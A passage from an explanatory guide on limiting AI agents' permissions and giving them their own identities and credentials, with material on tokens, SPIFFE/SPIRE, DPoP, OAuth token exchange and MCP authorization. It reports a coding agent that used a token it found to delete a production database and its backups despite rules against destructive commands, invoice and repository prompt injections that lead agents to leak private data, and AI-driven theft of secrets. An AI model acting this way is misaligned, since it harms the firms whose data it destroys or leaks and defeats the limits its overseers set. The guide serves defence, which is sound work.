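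The two finance permissions are harder to judge because the assistant never holds the finance-folder key. It receives answers that the reporting agent produced with the key. Help Net Security describes the same arrangement among the agents Arrakis studied, where one agent receives output produced with another's permissions without being given those permissions. Checking only the assistant's credentials would therefore miss its access to the contracts. The reporting agent might refuse some requests, but unless a hard limit forces it to, it is safest to count everything it could return as within the assistant's reach.

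Before removing anything, the firm can calculate what the removal would achieve. *VERA* (2026), which concerns the withdrawal of delegated authority, takes the difference between two searches. If D is the set of arrows the firm cuts, what the assistant loses is

reach(G) \ reach(G without D).

If the firm deletes the HR token from the configuration file, E falls from nine to seven, unless the same folder holds a backup copy of the file. The search then still reaches the token through the copy, and E stays at nine. Revoking the token at the HR system works whatever copies exist, because it cuts the arrows that lead out of the token, so the firm should revoke first and delete afterwards. If it then turns off sending mail and reading payment history, E falls to five, and blocking the reporting agent brings it to three.

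The firm may be unable to remove some of the excess access. The bank, for example, might offer only one scope that covers both payments and history. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and found that most asked for unrestricted read and write access although they needed only a small part of the data. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, so they may have missed some legitimate uses. If a service offers no narrower scope, the firm can at least record the excess and decide who accepts the risk.

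### A token for web domains that could delete a database

In a 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, a coding agent reached a token by a path like the one to the HR token. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation Railway offered, including deletion.

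The agent deleted the firm's production database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that Jer Crane, the firm's founder, said the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. Rental companies lost bookings made since then. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the firm could not fully recover its recent data, but Financial Express says Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

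Most of this account comes from Crane, who blames Cursor and Railway and has drawn criticism himself. He also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed and broken its safety rules. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question. There is better evidence that the token had broad permissions, because Railway's chief executive replied publicly that the deletion should not have been possible.

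No attacker was involved, and the instructions against destructive commands did not prevent the deletion. An inventory might also have missed the danger if it had recorded the token by its purpose, "web domains". Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could do more. The second step should record what the service lets a token do. The firm can learn this from the provider's documentation or by testing the token on a system that contains nothing valuable.

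Agents may also be more likely than people to use access they happen to find. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that models often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that some switch to a more powerful one after a temporary failure. The tests were simulated and used small sets of interchangeable tools, so the results don't show how often this happens in real deployments. But the agent at PocketOS did encounter something close to a temporary failure.

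An agent can expose a credential just by reading it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from NordLayer, a security vendor, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read entire configuration files in 10 sessions and leaked production passwords and HR tokens. This is one vendor's account of one case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Once a file is in the prompt, any password in it also reaches the company that runs the model and any log of the conversation. If the accounts-payable assistant has ever loaded the HR token into a prompt, the firm should replace the token even if nobody has misused it.

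Exposed credentials also widened the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacking agents collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised the breach was its own only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found and learned that they were already revoked.

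### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. If an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out, a stranger can hide an instruction in the text that leads the agent to send them the private data. Security writers call this combination the lethal trifecta. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A single token gave the agent access to both the public and private repositories.

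In the example, the invoice mailbox supplies the untrusted text, the HR token gives access to the private data, and outgoing mail provides a way to send that data out. A stranger could send an invoice containing instructions for the assistant to attach the staff records to a reply. None of the three permissions would allow this by itself. Removing the HR token protects the staff records, and turning off outgoing mail removes the easiest way to leak data.

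Parkinson and colleagues adopt the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something in one session. The assistant breaks this rule even with only the three permissions its task needs. The mailbox holds strangers' text and suppliers' payment details. Preparing a payment changes something, and the payment carries money and a reference to an outside account. The firm can split the work between two agents, restrict what may flow from the mailbox into a payment, or rely on Dana's approval, which, as the doctored invoice showed, is not a strong safeguard by itself.

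Revoking a permission mid-session doesn't fully undo the combination. If the assistant has already read the staff records, they remain in its prompt after the firm revokes the HR token. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting every permission an agent has held since its session began, and starting again only when the program discards the agent's context.

The three parts need not come from one supplier. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for tools that could take part in such an attack. They found 1,062 (8.7%), spread over 370 servers. These are tools that could be misused, and many of them are useful tools that no firm would install together. However, a web reader from one server, a file reader from another and a mail tool from a third can form the combination even if each server passed its own review.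 A firm therefore has to run the check on each agent's full set of tools.

### Measuring the excess

For the fourth step, the firm needs to know which permissions the task requires. The assistant's logs show which ones it used, but an agent may use a permission without needing it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. It generates tasks that a skill claims to support, then runs the skill with a suspect action removed. The action counts as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. One skill that charts a person's working hours also sent the report to an outside Telegram account and collected the user's command history.

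Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. On 200 hand-labelled skills, their method scored 94.53% on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Half of those 200 skills were excessive, a much larger share than the method found in the marketplaces. False alarms make up more of the detections when true cases are rarer, so the real marketplace share may be somewhat below 9.6%. It could also be higher, because the method misses behaviour that appears neither in a skill's files nor when it runs.

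Dana's firm can run a similar test without the software. It could copy the assistant, turn off the copy's outgoing mail and give it 50 old invoices. If all 50 reach the correct payment screen, the assistant probably doesn't need to send mail to pay an invoice. The sample might miss rare work, such as a year-end query to a supplier, so the owner needs a quick way to restore a permission.

Measurements of MCP servers are harder to interpret. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 servers and found that 1,438 used the network, 1,237 used system functions such as starting other programs, and 613 used files. These counts include access that servers need, such as network access for a server that fetches web pages. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, come closer to measuring unnecessary access. They found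 that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) could work with files although their stated purpose was something else. The researchers treat this only as a reason to look further, since a memory tool, for example, has to store its notes somewhere.

They then tested selected servers by planting a false credential outside the area each tool should need. In 150 instances, they confirmed that a tool could reveal something it should not, and that a sandbox stopped this without breaking normal use. A server on a user's computer typically runs with all of that user's file permissions, and approving a tool call doesn't narrow them. The graph therefore needs an arrow from such a server to every file its user can open, regardless of the tool's description.

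Excess access is common even in software without agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studied serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Those with wildcard permissions, which cover a whole group of operations at once, could have done without 99.02% of their privileges. According to Parkinson and colleagues, excess access persists because the people and programs that hold it seldom use it. It is a greater risk with an agent, which may try whatever access it finds when its first attempt fails.

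### Agents missing from the inventory

An inventory built from project records will miss agents that never had a project.

| Where the agent is | Why the list misses it | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| On an employee's laptop | It uses the employee's login, and no central system registers it | Tool-server configuration files, traffic to model providers, far more requests under one name than a person could make |
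| Inside a business application | An employee built it from a menu, and the application stores its connections | Permissions for outside apps that no team recognises, webhooks, new automation accounts |
| In a forgotten project | Its owner left or the work ended | Keys without an owner, calls at the same minute every night, no recorded run for months |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it helps to ask the person whose name is on the login or the bill. A shared key makes that person much harder to identify, which is one reason to give each agent its own key.

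Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many agents are still missing. Suppose the firm finds 40 agents through its app permissions and 30 through network traffic, with 20 on both lists. It has found 50 different agents. The app-permissions search found 20 of the 30 agents seen in network traffic, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all agents, the total is about 40 ÷ 2/3 = 60, so about 10 remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because agents missed by one search are often missed by the other. For example, an agent on a personal laptop with a personal account may appear on neither list.

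The inventory also goes out of date even when nobody adds an agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers switch on new tools automatically when a server adds them. If the supplier-register server gained a tool for editing records, the assistant could have it the same day. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a slower process, in which new features request additional scopes and nobody withdraws those scopes when the features are removed. The firm needs to repeat the search whenever a tool, scope or owner changes, and compare the new set of permissions with the last one.

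## Giving an agent its own identity and credentials

Once Dana's firm has limited the assistant to the three permissions it needs, the firm must decide how the assistant will identify itself to the bank. The assistant could sign in with Dana's login or send a shared API key, a fixed string that several of the firm's programs attach to their requests. It could also use a general service account, a non-human account that the firm keeps for all its finance automation, or have its own identity.

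| Choice | What the bank's log shows | Who can answer for a payment | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana | Dana on paper, though she may not have made the request | Everything Dana can do, including approving payments |
| Shared API key | The key, or only the firm | The firm, but no particular program or person | Everything the key allows, to anyone who holds it |
| General service account | "Finance automation" | The team that runs the account | The combined access of every program that uses it |
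| The assistant's own identity | The assistant, and possibly which copy of it | The assistant's named owner | The assistant's three permissions, until the credential expires |

If the firm's programs share a key and a payment goes to the wrong account, the firm cannot tell from the bank's log which program sent it. Replacing the key as a precaution stops every program that uses it from working. NIST adds that an API key provides no proof of who is calling and usually gives broad access to a service.

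A service account is better than a shared key because it can have its own roles and owner. But it tends to gain a role with each new program that uses it, and anyone who steals its credentials gets all of those roles. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack through two service principals, the accounts that programs use in Microsoft's cloud. One had broad roles over storage and databases, and the attacker used it to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted accounts were lost, though resource locks and deletion protection stopped some of the attempts. Multifactor authentication for employees didn't help, because the attacker signed in with valid application credentials.

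NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. This is clearly the best of the four choices for the assistant, but the bank's log would name the assistant and not Dana, who asked for the payment. Recording both requires a token that names both. A separate identity also limits the damage from a leak only if its permissions are narrow. An assistant with its own identity but the same roles as that service principal could do the same damage.

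### A leaked secret and a five-minute theft

A program with its own identity still has to prove it, and many do so with an application secret, which works like a password. The program sends the secret to an authorization server and receives access tokens in return. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers searching GitHub, the code-hosting site, for such secrets. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out security tests. With a secret, they could take over the application and act inside the organisation using that application.

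Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an agent that searched public code, found an application secret and signed in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. Five minutes after starting the search, it began pulling data from Azure Key Vault, where firms store passwords and keys. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help.

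Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security attributes the theft to an agent running ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The campaign was wider than this case. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that someone at a single internet address had been using still-valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations' systems since 28 October.

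Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft says ARTEX uses existing attack techniques. By default, it does not hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries, so a firm has a fair chance of noticing an attack, although a five-minute theft may be over before anyone reads the alarm.

Deleting a leaked secret from the code doesn't make the secret safe. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave an ARTEX agent access to it. In every run in which it investigated, the agent found eight of them, including a key deleted in the next saved version of the code. The model declined to use what it found, so the test shows only how easy the secrets were to find. GitGuardian also reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in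 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company benefits from alarm about leaks, but it got this figure by retesting the secrets.

### A one-year secret and a ten-minute token

A secret that lasts a year is valid for 525,600 minutes. Suppose a credential leaks at a random moment in its life and a thief needs *a* minutes to find and use it. If the credential lasts *L* minutes, the chance that it still works when the thief is ready is

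1 − a/L, or zero if a is greater than L.

| Time from leak to use | One-year secret still works | Ten-minute token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.999% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 99.99% | 0% |
| 30 days | 91.8% | 0% |

A short-lived token gives excellent protection against an attacker who finds it in old logs, but it works only half the time against an attack as fast as the one Microsoft reported. An attacker who gets in may also create keys, accounts or role assignments that outlast the token, so Help Net Security advises firms to look for new ones after any exposure.

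Short-lived tokens alone would not have prevented the theft in Microsoft's case. The attacker had the secret that the application used to obtain tokens, and could have requested a new token every ten minutes until somebody revoked the secret. If the assistant keeps a one-year secret in a file to fetch its ten-minute tokens, anyone who steals that secret can keep obtaining tokens for up to a year.

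It is better not to store a secret at all. According to Infobae, Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them. The cloud platform then authenticates the application, so developers don't need to keep a credential in their code.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that offers something similar across different clouds and a firm's own machines. It defines a format for names and for the short-lived certificates or signed tokens that prove them. A name consists of a trust domain, which usually stands for the organisation, and a path such as "accounts-payable/assistant".

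SPIRE is software that issues these documents. It has a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE's developers call the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. It works by attestation, which means establishing what a program is from evidence that the program doesn't supply itself:

1. An administrator registers the assistant's name on the server, together with the properties a program must have to receive it. These might be a particular machine group, system account and container image, the packaged file from which the program starts.
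2. When a machine starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is on. It might present a document signed by the cloud provider or use a key held in the machine's security chip.
3. The server checks this evidence, gives the helper an identity of its own and tells it which names its machine may host.
4. The assistant starts and asks the helper for its identity through a local connection. It presents no password.
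5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's account, image and other properties.
6. If the properties match the registration, the assistant receives a certificate signed by the server and the private key that goes with it. The helper replaces both before they expire. By default, a certificate lasts an hour.

A thief who ran a copy of the assistant's code on a laptop would get nothing, because the laptop would fail at the second step. The assistant also has no password that someone could leak to GitHub.

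Attestation has limits. Every program that runs under the same account, from the same image and on the same machine group gets the same name, so the registration has to be specific. An attacker who takes full control of a machine can collect the identity of every program on it. An assistant that has followed the hidden text in the doctored invoice still receives a new certificate, because the invoice changes none of the properties that SPIRE checks.

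The bank must also agree to accept documents from the firm's SPIRE server. If it does, the assistant can use its certificate instead of an application secret to request a token from the bank's authorization server. If the bank offers only API keys, the firm must still protect a long-lived secret, though it can keep the key in a vault rather than in the assistant's files.

### Making a stolen token useless

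The token that the bank issues is still normally a bearer token, which works for a thief as well as for the assistant. DPoP, an extension of OAuth whose name stands for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties the token to a key:

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When it requests a token, it attaches a short proof that it has signed with the private key.
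3. The authorization server checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. For each request to the payment service, the assistant signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The payment service checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token and refuses the request if anything differs.

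A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a proof, so the payment service refuses the request. Copying an old proof along with the token helps the thief very little, because the proof is valid for only one type of request to one address and soon expires. The service can also store each proof's unique number and refuse any proof that repeats one.

This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If the assistant writes the key and the token to the same file, anyone who steals that file gets both. A security chip that signs without releasing the key is safer, although an attacker who controls the assistant's machine could still make the chip sign requests. The payment service must also reject the token if it arrives without a proof.

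DPoP also doesn't sign the content of the request. The proof covers that the assistant is sending a payment instruction to the bank, but not the £1,840 or the account number, which ordinary encryption protects in transit. If the model has already put the attacker's account number into the instruction, the program around the model still signs a valid proof for the request.

### What the identifier should name

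"The accounts-payable assistant" could mean the deployment, which is the service the firm set up for a purpose and placed under an owner. It could also mean one running copy, or the model version, instructions or tools behind it. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked industry which metadata should define an agent's identity, and whether an identity should persist or be tied to a task.

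Two cases help to choose between the candidates. In one, the firm replaces the model and changes nothing else. In the other, it runs a thousand copies of the assistant at a time, each for five minutes.

| What the name denotes | The model changes | A thousand short-lived copies |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The name stays, so the log hides the change | One name and one set of permissions, but the log can't separate the copies |
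| Running copy | New copies get new names anyway, so the change doesn't stand out | 288,000 names a day |
| Model version | The name changes, and somebody must move the permissions | All copies share a name with every other agent on that model |
| Instructions | The name stays, but a corrected typing error would change it | All copies share a name |
| Tools | The name stays | All copies share a name with any agent that has the same tools |

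None of the candidates is enough by itself. Permissions fit best with the deployment, because it has a purpose and an owner and outlasts any one copy. Records need to identify the running copy as well, so that if the firm pays an invoice twice, an investigator can tell whether one copy retried or two copies picked up the same email.

The model version, instructions and tools belong in a configuration record attached to the name. The firm can calculate a fingerprint

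c = H(model version, instructions, tool list),

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that almost certainly changes if the input does. The bank's log might then show the assistant, copy 4,417, configuration *c*. If wrong payments begin on the day that *c* changes, the firm knows where to look first, provided it has kept the old configuration to compare. It can also refuse to issue credentials to any configuration that nobody has tested. The name and its permissions then survive a model change, but the new model can't use them until someone has approved it.

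The model version is the hardest part to verify. SPIRE can check the image the assistant starts from, including the instructions if they are inside it. But the model often runs on another company's servers, and the assistant has access only to the model name it requested and the name the provider returned. If the provider changes the model behind that name, *c* stays the same. A firm that cares about this should request a fixed model version and treat the provider's answer as an unverified claim.

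One SPIRE registration is enough for all thousand copies, because they match the same properties. However, SPIRE's helper normally gives matching copies on one machine the same certificate and key, so the certificate can't be used to distinguish them. Each copy can create its own DPoP key when it starts, and nobody has to register that key. The key's fingerprint then identifies the copy in the bank's log. NIST warns that firms often run short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials. Here, a one-hour certificate would stay valid for 55 minutes after the copy that used it had stopped.

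### Registration, ownership and retirement

The inventory described earlier can become the register of identities. Each agent's entry needs a name, a purpose, an owner, the approved configuration and a renewal deadline. The system that issues credentials should check the register before issuing one, because otherwise an unregistered agent can work as well as a registered one.

The owner should be someone who understands the agent's work and can switch it off. For the assistant, this might be the head of accounts payable, with a deputy to cover holidays. Dana would be a poor choice because she requests individual payments but doesn't decide which model or tools the assistant has. When an owner leaves, the firm should name another before the account closes. An entry that reaches its renewal date without an owner should lose its credentials, even though this will occasionally stop a useful agent.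 People will notice that it has stopped, and someone will usually take ownership within a day.

To retire an agent, the firm should first turn off its triggers and stop issuing it credentials, then revoke any credentials that remain. These may include a refresh token at the bank, which isn't cancelled when the firm deletes the agent's entry from its register. The firm also has to check whether the agent created any accounts or keys, and whether another program depends on it. It should keep the old name in its records and never reuse it, because a new agent with that name would appear to have made the old one's payments. Withdrawing access from an agent in the middle of a task raises further problems, which belong under revocation.

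### Products and NIST's project

According to NIST, many identity vendors are building registries, credentials and policy management for agents. In November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365, which keeps a register of agents from Microsoft and other suppliers and applies access rules to them. It works with Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in the directory that lists a firm's employees. Amazon's AgentCore Identity gives each agent an identity and keeps its credentials for outside services in a vault. Google uses the SPIFFE standard for the identities of agents on its hosting platform and ties their access tokens to a certificate. Okta, which sells identity systems that work across clouds, lets a firm register agents in its directory under a human owner.

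All four assume that an agent should have a separate account. They work best inside the systems their makers control. An identity from Microsoft or Google will not appear in the bank's log unless the bank accepts it, so before Dana's firm buys one, it should ask which of the services the assistant uses would accept it. Consumer services are further behind. NIST says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, is exploring ways to issue credentials to agents and bind them to users, but this work is at an early stage.

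NIST's project is also at an early stage. It belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that works with industry to build working demonstrations of security standards. Booth and colleagues published the concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The centre has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now accepts feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The page still lists the project as soliciting comments, and the centre has not yet decided whether a demonstration is the best way to help.

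NIST drew on the comments for its post on agent identity, so the problems it covers suggest what worried people: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under local user accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. NIST argues that firms can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens and needn't wait for new standards. This seems right for a firm's own systems, where SPIFFE and OAuth are available today. NIST has also published draft guidance on managing tokens (NISTIR 8587).

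### Knowing who acted is not enough

Several readers who commented on NIST's post objected that knowing an agent's identity doesn't show whether its action was legitimate. David Forbes, whose company works on this problem, argued that a system should establish that each consequential action is authorized before taking it, and should not act if it can't. Another reader wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

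The doctored invoice would succeed even if the assistant had an attested certificate, a ten-minute token and a valid DPoP proof. A strong identity could even make matters worse if it led the firm to check payments less carefully.

But the further controls Forbes asks for depend on the assistant having its own identity. The firm wants the bank to let the assistant prepare payments but let only Dana approve them. If both use Dana's login, the bank can't apply that rule, because refusing the assistant would also mean refusing Dana. Once the assistant has its own login, the bank can refuse its approvals and still accept hers.

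## Letting an agent act for a user without posing as the user

Once the assistant has its own login, the bank can tell its requests from Dana's. The bank also needs to know when the assistant is working for Dana, because it should prepare a payment only for someone with the authority to pay. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard, lets a program trade the tokens it holds for a new one that carries this information.

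*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets the server issue a token for impersonation, which identifies only the user, or for delegation, which also identifies the program acting for the user. An impersonation token can be narrow in scope, short-lived or valid for only one use, so it needn't give the program much power, but it always hides the fact that the program is using it.

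### Two tokens for Dana's request

These tokens are often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed documents made up of named statements called claims. The table shows the decoded contents of two tokens that the bank might issue at 10:00 for Dana's request. Suppose the bank's "payments" scope covers both preparing and approving payments.

| Claim | Meaning | Token that names only Dana | Token that names both |
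|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | Bank's authorization server | Bank's authorization server |
| `sub` | Whose authority it carries | Dana | Dana |
| `act` | Who is acting for that person | (absent) | Accounts-payable assistant |
| `aud` | Which service should accept it | Payment service | Payment service |
| `scope` | What it allows | payments | payments |
| `exp` | When it expires | 10:10 | 10:10 |

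The only difference is the `act` (actor) claim. The bank can use it to let actors prepare payments but not approve them.

| The assistant's request | With the token that names only Dana | With the token that names both |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a payment of £1,840 | Allowed. Log: "Dana prepared a payment" | Allowed. Log: "Assistant prepared a payment for Dana" |
| Approve that payment | Allowed. Log: "Dana approved a payment" | Refused. Log: "Assistant, acting for Dana, tried to approve a payment" |

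The rule works only if the payment service checks the `act` claim. A service that checks only `sub` would treat the two tokens alike and let the assistant approve its own payments. The firm can test this by having the assistant try to approve a payment in a test account.

### The exchange, step by step

The assistant starts with a token that Dana obtained by signing in and a second token that proves its own identity.

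1. The assistant asks the bank's authorization server for an exchange. It sends Dana's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and states which service it wants to call and what scope it needs.
2. The assistant authenticates itself to the server, for example with the certificate it received from SPIRE.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this assistant act for Dana at the payment service.
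4. If so, the server returns a new token with its lifetime in seconds. If the scope is different from the one requested, the server must state it.
5. The assistant sends the new token to the payment service with its payment instruction.

Several of these safeguards are optional. The standard does not require an actor token, and even when the assistant sends one, the server decides whether the new token names both parties. The standard also lets a server skip the second step, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who stole Dana's token could then trade it for others. A supplier that claims to "support token exchange" therefore may not support delegation, so the firm should decode a test token and look for the `act` claim.

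The request should also be narrow. If the assistant lists several scopes and several services in one request, it is asking for every listed scope at every listed service. A request to read and write at both the supplier register and the bank therefore covers four permissions, including writing to the register, which the assistant doesn't need. The assistant can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

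An exchange normally leaves the old tokens valid. If the payment service also accepts Dana's original token, the assistant could keep using it and appear in the log as Dana. The bank can prevent this by naming a different service in the original token's `aud` claim, so the assistant can exchange the token but can't pay with it. The standard also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If Dana's token is revoked at 10:02, the new one may still work until 10:10 unless the bank has built a way to cancel both.

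### A delegation token signed by the user

In a token exchange, the bank relies on its authorization server's word that the assistant is acting for Dana. South and colleagues propose that the user should sign the delegation herself. Dana would sign in to an OpenID provider, a service that vouches for users' identities to other services, and register the assistant there. The assistant would then carry three tokens:

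- **A user ID token**, signed by the provider, which identifies Dana. Many websites already use such tokens for ordinary logins.
- **An agent ID token**, which identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities, its limitations and its relationships to other systems.
- **A delegation token**, signed by Dana, which authorises the assistant to act for her. It refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, and states its limits and when it expires.

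A service that trusts the provider checks that both ID tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them and that Dana signed it. An attacker could not attach her delegation to another agent, because that agent's ID token would have a different hash. The delegation token can also include an address where the service can check for revocation and another where it can record what the agent did.

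Describing an agent's limitations in its token is useful for more than security. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text. A medical portal gives it a patient's full file, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent makes a recommendation without the video. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

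A signature from Dana is stronger evidence of her consent than a statement by the bank's server. But an ordinary login doesn't give her a key for signing delegation tokens, so the firm would have to provide one and protect it. If the assistant could use that key, it could write its own permissions. Dana's signature also doesn't prove that she understood the limits she signed.

Verifiable credentials could carry the same information. These are signed statements that a holder can present without going through a central provider. South and colleagues note that they can reveal less about the user, since the holder can disclose only the facts that a service needs. But existing login systems have well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one service, and verifiable credentials would have to reproduce these functions. The proposal includes no trial of the design,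 so it doesn't show how well users would manage such tokens.

### Carrying authority to another company

Suppose another company hosts the firm's supplier register. Dana signs in to it through the firm's identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. The assistant needs a token from the hosting company, which doesn't know the assistant but already trusts the firm's identity provider to identify Dana.

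*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses this existing trust. The assistant gives the identity provider proof of Dana's login and asks for access to the register. If the firm's policy allows this, the provider returns a signed JWT addressed to the hosting company's authorization server. The assistant exchanges the JWT there for an ordinary access token for the register.

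Dana doesn't have to approve a consent screen for each connection, and the firm can decide centrally which agents may connect to which services. But an administrator's mistake can open a service for every employee at once. The hosting company still decides what its own token allows. The grant works only if the two companies already have a login arrangement.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version. A program exchanges its token for a JWT grant at its own organisation's authorization server, then presents the grant to the other organisation's authorization server. Both documents are drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The draft by Parecki and colleagues was in its fifth version in May 2026 and had not yet become a standard.

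Transaction Tokens, another IETF draft, cover the internal calls that follow a request's arrival. When the assistant's instruction reaches the bank, the payment service may call a fraud checker, which calls a customer database, before a ledger service records the payment. Each service might see only the one that called it. With Transaction Tokens, a service inside the bank issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the original request and its important details, and every later call carries the token.

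Here, the token could record Dana, the assistant, the £1,840 and the destination account. If a faulty or compromised service then requested £18,400, the ledger could compare the amounts and reject the payment. According to NIST, the aim is to help ensure that authority shrinks as programs pass it on. This protection works only if the ledger makes the comparison. If the original instruction contained an attacker's account number, the token would preserve that too.

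### What MCP requires

The assistant might reach the register or the bank through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The protocol's current rules date from 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), which sells login systems, still described them as current in September. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Its rules cover servers that an agent reaches over HTTP, the web's protocol. A server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as settings on the user's computer.

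A server that supports authorization under these rules relies on OAuth 2.1. The requirements that matter most to Dana's firm are these:

- When the agent's software asks for a token, it must name the MCP server where it will use it.
- It must send the token with every request and never put it in a web address.
- The server must check that the token is meant for it and refuse expired or invalid tokens.
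- The server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on.

The last two rules reduce the risk of a confused deputy. Without them, a malicious calendar server could take the token the assistant sent it and use it at the bank. An MCP server in front of the bank also can't forward the assistant's token to the bank's payment service. It needs a separate token, which it could obtain by token exchange. In October 2025, South reported that MCP had not fully standardised this second connection, between the MCP server and the service behind it, and that many developers built their own solutions. The bank's log may therefore name only the MCP server unless the server's developer has made it pass on Dana's and the assistant's names.

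The July rules also discourage dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with an authorization server. South had criticised this method because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable person or company. The preferred replacement identifies a program by a web address where the server can fetch a description of it. This links the program to whoever controls the address but doesn't show that they are honest.

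Otsuka and colleagues object that once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a further credential check. The July rules allow a server to demand additional scopes for a particular operation and to determine those scopes from the details of the request, but they don't require a server to separate its tools in this way.

Requests for additional scopes can also make permissions accumulate. If the assistant can already read and later needs to write, its software should request both permissions to keep read access. After several tasks, the token may cover everything the assistant has needed so far. The firm can avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow token.

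### A chain in which authority shrinks

Suppose the assistant asks a checking agent to compare the prepared payment with the supplier register before Dana sees it. At the bank, the three have the following authority:

| Holder | Read | Prepare | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | All the firm's payments | Payments up to £5,000 | Payments up to £5,000 |
| Assistant | The payment it prepares | £1,840 to one supplier's account | Nothing |
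| Checking agent | The same payment | Nothing | Nothing |

This is attenuation. If A is the set of actions that each holder may take, then

A(checking agent) ⊆ A(assistant) ⊆ A(Dana),

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The assistant needs permission to read the payment even if it never does so, because it can't pass on a permission that it doesn't have.

The firm can create this chain by token exchange. The assistant requests a read-only token for the checking agent from the bank's authorization server, which refuses any request for more authority than the assistant has. The server's signature proves only that it issued the token, not that it checked the request against the assistant's authority. A badly configured server could sign a token that gives the checking agent £5,000 of authority.

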